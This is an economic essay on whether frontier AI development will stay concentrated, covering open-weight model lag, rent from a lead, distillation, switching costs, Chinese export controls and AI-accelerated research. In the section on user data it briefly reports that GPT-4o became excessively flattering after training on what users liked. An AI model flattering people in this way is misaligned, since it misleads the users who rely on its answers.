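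In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) predict that concentration will fall among the firms that use AI. In their model, large firms gain market share until about 15% of firms have adopted AI and lose it after that, and adoption in the United States is about 18%. But the model assumes a very large number of competing AI producers, so it can't be used to predict whether AI's suppliers will remain few.

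### How far behind open-weight models are

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

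In *Prediction*, Dborin had forecast that an open-weight model at the frontier would come out on that same December 3. Lags have varied too much for such precise forecasts. By Raschka's measure, flagship open-weight models have mostly been two to six months behind at release, with no clear trend. Epoch AI once estimated the average lag at three months, and its newer estimate, for models since January 2026, is four months.

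The lag depends heavily on the test. On Raschka's index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. In a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, the same model scored 86 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until that December.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the model was four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on longer exercises. The institute's earlier internal estimate was six to ten months, so the gap may be closing.

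Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The training data of closed models may include public questions too, so this difference doesn't prove that open-weight developers are tuning their models to the tests. Still, a buyer with unusual work should probably expect a lag of more than four months.

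### How a lag limits rent

Return to the bookkeeper who cost $10 million to make. Ten thousand copies of her, each earning $4 an hour, bring in $5 million a month above their running cost of $1 an hour. Now suppose that an equally good open-weight bookkeeper appears after some months, and competition between hosts then pushes the price down to $1. Over her whole career,

rent = $5 million × lag in months − $10 million.

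With a lag of a year, the owner earns $50 million of rent, as in the original example. The rent falls to $10 million with a lag of four months and to $5 million with three. At two months the owner breaks even, and with any shorter lag nobody would have made her.

The lag therefore limits how much a developer can afford to spend on each model. If the next bookkeeping model costs $30 million, the developer needs six months without an equal competitor to recover the money. A developer can avoid this limit by selling to more customers, charging more while the lead lasts, or finding work that followers' models can't yet do.

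Goldstein and Salib similarly think a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A leader that stays ahead can therefore keep earning rent from new tasks, even if it loses its rent on each ability within months.

How much customers will pay for a lead of a few months depends on how fast models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that the length closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. By these estimates, closed models can complete tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If progress were twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be about 3,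 so the same lag can become more valuable to the leader.

Mozilla concludes that open-weight and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. This is consistent with usage on gateways, where open-weight models process most of the tokens but customers still spend most of their money on closed ones.

### Cheaper ways to catch up

Followers can save money by waiting. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer saves 29% by waiting four months, 41% by waiting six and 65% by waiting a year.

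Those savings are too small to support the essay's claim that matching the best model six months later is cheap. In its main example, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, but 21 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Halving every eight months would have reduced that to about $16 million by the time of V3, so either DeepSeek beat the trend or the two figures measure different things.

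The $5 million also leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy what DeepSeek did. Their second point is better than the first because it explains why old abilities become cheap for everyone, but a developer trying to stay six months behind the leader can't wait for someone else to publish the method.

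They also argue that performance rises slowly with computing power, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes a thousand times as much, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets 79% of the leader's performance. In Sutton's model, a cost that rises this steeply leaves room for six suppliers.

But a worker's value to customers may not be proportional to performance. A bookkeeper who gets 80% of the accounts right may be worth much less than 80% as much as one who gets them all right, because someone has to find the mistakes.

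A developer can also catch up by distilling a rival's model, which saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The developer still needs its own hardware and usually its own base model. It also has to wait until the rival sells access, so a leader could protect its best model by using it only internally, though it would lose the revenue from selling access.

In August and September, Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its rules, most of them reportedly AI labs distilling Claude. If open-weight developers depended on Claude's answers, their lag should have grown afterward. But Moonshot's lag shrank from 95 days when Kimi K3 came out in July to 64 days with K3.1 Pro in November. This is weak evidence that developers didn't depend on Claude, since Moonshot may not have been among the labs Anthropic cut off, and any developer could have kept answers it had already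 collected or used another company's models.

### Buyers who can leave

When customers can switch AI developers easily, a developer that is behind can win business sooner as its models improve. Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, surveyed business leaders and found that companies were buying from several AI providers at once, probably because earlier technologies had locked them in. A company that already has accounts with three developers can easily send its next task to a different one.

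Moving an established system costs more. Suppose a company rents a hundred AI bookkeepers for a total of 200,000 hours a year, and switching models would cost it $100,000 for moving files, rewriting instructions and checking the new model's work. That is 50 cents an hour over one year. If an equally good model becomes available at $1 an hour, the old supplier can still charge almost $1.50, and the company wouldn't save money in the first year by switching.

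A switching cost like this lets the leader keep some of its rent after losing its technical lead. It also explains how a company can use several suppliers yet rarely move a working system from one to another. Moving agents could become harder as they take on longer jobs and accumulate more instructions and records, unless they also become good at moving themselves.

Goldstein and Salib add that customers may keep paying for two models because each is better at something. One model may solve a mathematics problem that another can't, while the other writes better code or has a manner people find less irritating. Such preferences protect suppliers that are behind on average, and would also help a second or third company at the frontier survive.

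### Whether weights will stay public

All of this depends on somebody continuing to publish the weights of good models. An open-weight developer pays for training and then lets other companies sell copies, so it has a reason to stop once its model is good enough to sell. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although both companies had published the weights of earlier flagship models.

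Some companies are moving in the other direction and publishing their weights. Amazon published Ergo's on December 1, and Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, when Washington also debated banning them and decided against it. Publishing weights can make sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere, such as a cloud company that profits from renting out the hardware that runs its free model.

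Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so Chinese policy matters. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. It would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs.

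The exemption protects companies that have built products on existing Kimi or DeepSeek weights. Access to future models is less certain, because their weights are not yet public and the government could refuse to license their release, even under simplified licensing. If it refused, Chinese companies could still sell access from their own servers. The same number of developers would compete for foreign customers, but foreign companies such as Harvey would have fewer base models to build on.

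Without Chinese models, the open-weight lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93. In the bookkeeping example, doubling the lag from three months to six raises the leader's rent from $5 million to $20 million. A Chinese decision to stop releasing open-weight models could therefore be worth a lot to developers in San Francisco.

Governments that want models of their own offer some protection against this. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla. A government can pay for such a model without expecting customers to cover the cost, perhaps because it wants good support for a local language or doesn't want to depend on a foreign company. The model will add a lineage, though it may not be widely used. Goldstein and Salib doubt that state-funded developers would do especially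 well in an industry that already attracts a lot of private money and competes hard for researchers.

### When AI speeds up its owner's research

Concentration would be most likely to last if a leading developer could use its own models to improve them faster than rivals improve theirs. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks looking for evidence of this at Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and the figure fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

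Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader doubles its pace and the follower doesn't. A year later, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from four months of old-rate progress to 16. Measured by the calendar, as Raschka measures it, the lag has grown only from four months to eight, because the leader now moves twice as fast. Calendar lags would therefore understate how fast the leader was pulling away.

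This has not clearly happened yet. Anthropic's speed-up seems to have begun around late 2025, so the lag should have grown noticeably by now if followers had kept their old pace. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose only from three months to four, and K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind. Followers have probably sped up too, perhaps by using the same models, which anyone can rent.

These comparisons use only models that the public can buy. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If developers increasingly keep their best models private, the lag measured from public models could stay at a few months while the real lag grew.

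OpenAI's data show an even sharper change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed how well 13 of OpenAI's base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. The models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This measure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what models learn later from practicing tasks.

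Both changes might have ordinary explanations. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was catching up all at once. nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun on the same forum in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's speed-up might be the same improvement arriving a year later.

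Each of these explanations describes a company catching up rather than pulling ahead of its rivals. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI found a better method, dominated the frontier for a while, and then lost its advantage once Anthropic learned to do the same. That pattern would keep several companies at the frontier. But neither writer could see Anthropic's internal data, whereas METR could see at least some of it.

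The public can't easily judge METR's reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that rivals could use, and that part will last only until somebody leaks the knowledge, publishes it or discovers it independently.

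Leading developers might also slow down on purpose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for each lab to adopt common limits and not cross them until it is better at understanding and monitoring its models. If the leaders stopped at a limit for six months, and followers four months behind did not, the followers would overtake them. Voluntary pacing would therefore tend to spread the frontier among more companies, which is one reason leaders may be reluctant to try it alone.

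### User data and bundles

Goldstein and Salib think user data gives the leaders little advantage. Developers now improve models mostly by having them practice on difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, so designing good problems matters more than having many customers. Training too much on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

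Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs may start training models directly on feedback from users as they work, and calls this the first clear technical area in which closed labs could dominate open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights usually doesn't see how most copies are used, so it would get much less of this feedback.

User feedback could be important for long tasks that are hard to turn into exercises, such as managing a client over several months. But the company that owns the product may see more of this feedback than the company that trained the model. If a law firm corrects a contract in Harvey's software, Harvey knows what was wrong with it. Successful product companies might therefore train their own models to use this data, which would add lineages.

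Bundling could reduce the number of products without any change at the frontier. Asoni and colleagues observe that entrants in search and social media couldn't undercut incumbents whose price was zero. AI is different because every answer uses costly hardware. But if an office suite includes an assistant at no extra charge, a rival assistant has to be enough better to justify its full price. Bundling can also keep a company with a slightly worse model competitive, so it might help Google remain a third supplier at the frontier.

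### The argument over natural monopoly

If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, a natural monopoly is a market in which

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

The bookkeeping market satisfies this condition. One developer can supply 20 million hours for $30 million, of which $10 million is for making the bookkeeper. Two developers supplying 10 million hours each would spend $40 million in total, because each would have to make its own bookkeeper.

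Narechania applied this reasoning to machine learning in 2022, and added that a leader with more users would collect more training data and improve further. He and Sitaraman have proposed remedies that include regulating prices and quality, as governments do for utilities, and financing competitors or a public alternative. They want governments to act before one firm becomes too powerful to regulate.

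Goldstein and Salib reply that duplicated costs matter little if they are small compared with the market. They compare a training run of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with more than $10 billion of annual revenue. The duplicated costs are much larger than this comparison suggests, because each developer also has to pay for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than a third of its revenue on research compute.

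They are more persuasive about the benefits of duplication. Nobody knows which research ideas will work, so having several companies pursue different ones may be worth the extra expense. A regulator that fixed the quality and price of one company's model would have to guess what progress was possible. For now, they would leave the industry alone, partly because temporary profits at the frontier pay for the next improvement.

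Even their competitive scenario has only a few large suppliers. In it, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue in 2045, in a world economy of $672 trillion, but earn margins of only 1%. Each makes a profit of $100 billion a year, and nearly all the benefit goes to customers.

It isn't clear that such companies could keep training new models. Goldstein and Salib imagine prices that cover little more than the energy and computing used to run the models. Anthropic already expects to spend over $895 billion in the coming years, and in that future $100 billion might not pay for one year of research. Prices would have to be higher than Goldstein and Salib suppose, or spending at the frontier would have to fall.

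Asoni and colleagues also see no sign that one company is about to take the whole market. They point out that Google looked unbeatable in the 2010s and OpenAI in 2023, and that rivals caught up with both. They worry more about chips and computing infrastructure, which have fewer suppliers. They disclose that three of the four had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and that the fourth later joined an Anthropic advisory council.

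The paper's evidence on market entry has held up well, but spending has remained concentrated despite the many capable models available. Since the paper appeared in June 2025, open-weight developers have stayed a few months behind the frontier, while Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their combined share of business spending on APIs.

### If costs triple while revenue doubles

Suppose six suppliers at the frontier just cover their costs. Each year, the cost of staying there triples and the number of buyers doubles, while the range of prices buyers will pay stays the same. In the entry formula, *n* + 1 is proportional to the square root of the ratio of market size to fixed cost, so each year it falls to √(2/3), or about 82%, of its previous value. After three years it has fallen from 7 to 3.8, which leaves room for two suppliers.

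A simpler calculation gives the same answer. If each supplier's fixed cost is 10% of the market's revenue today, it will be 34% after three years. Two suppliers would need 68% of all revenue to cover their fixed costs, and three would need slightly more than all of it.

Suppose buyers are content with models six months old. Six months ago, a frontier model cost 1/√3, or about 58%, of what one costs now, and repeating that work today costs 59% of what it did then. A follower therefore pays about 34% of what the leader pays (0.58 × 0.59). Other buyers may never need more than today's best model can do, and the cost of supplying them halves every eight months.

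| Years from now | Buyers want the newest model | Buyers accept models six months old | Buyers need only today's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 38 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 93 |

If buyers accept models six months behind the frontier, there are five suppliers instead of two. Their number still falls, because the cost of staying six months behind also triples every year, but the decline is delayed by a little over two and a half years. If buyers need only a fixed level of ability, the number of suppliers grows, because that ability becomes cheaper while the market expands.

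The exact numbers aren't reliable. Each column treats the whole market as one kind of buyer, but buyers of identical bookkeepers wouldn't need 93 suppliers. The growth rates are also invented. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown much faster than twofold a year, and developers would presumably stop tripling their spending if revenue didn't keep up.

Bookkeeping may have a fixed standard, since a model that gets nearly every invoice right has little left to improve. In cybersecurity, litigation and scientific research, people often need to be better than a rival, so the standard rises as the best models improve. I expect many suppliers of models for bookkeeping and few for these competitive fields, even if the models for both descend from the same companies' research.

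### Evidence that would tell the scenarios apart

The most useful figure to follow is how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models on long tasks and on tests with unpublished questions. If the lag stays below six months while the leaders' research accelerates, followers are getting most of the benefit too. If it passes a year, the leaders' advantage is probably compounding. These comparisons omit the best private models, so outsiders would also need to know how long developers use a model internally before selling it.

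Prices would show whether followers' progress limits the leaders' rent. When an open-weight model matches a closed one, the closed model's owner should have to cut its price or lose much of its business within a few months. If customers keep paying the old price, switching costs or bundles are protecting the owner. If they move to the same owner's newer model, the owner is still earning rent by staying ahead.

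Assessments like METR's at smaller developers would help distinguish between the explanations for faster research. If Z.ai or Moonshot has sped up as much as Anthropic by renting similar tools, AI assistance is spreading through the industry rather than helping only the owner of the best model.

Lineages could become more or less concentrated depending on whether Moonshot and DeepSeek publish their next flagship models, how China's final list of controls applies to weights that aren't yet public, and whether companies like Cursor that begin training their own base models finish and keep using them.
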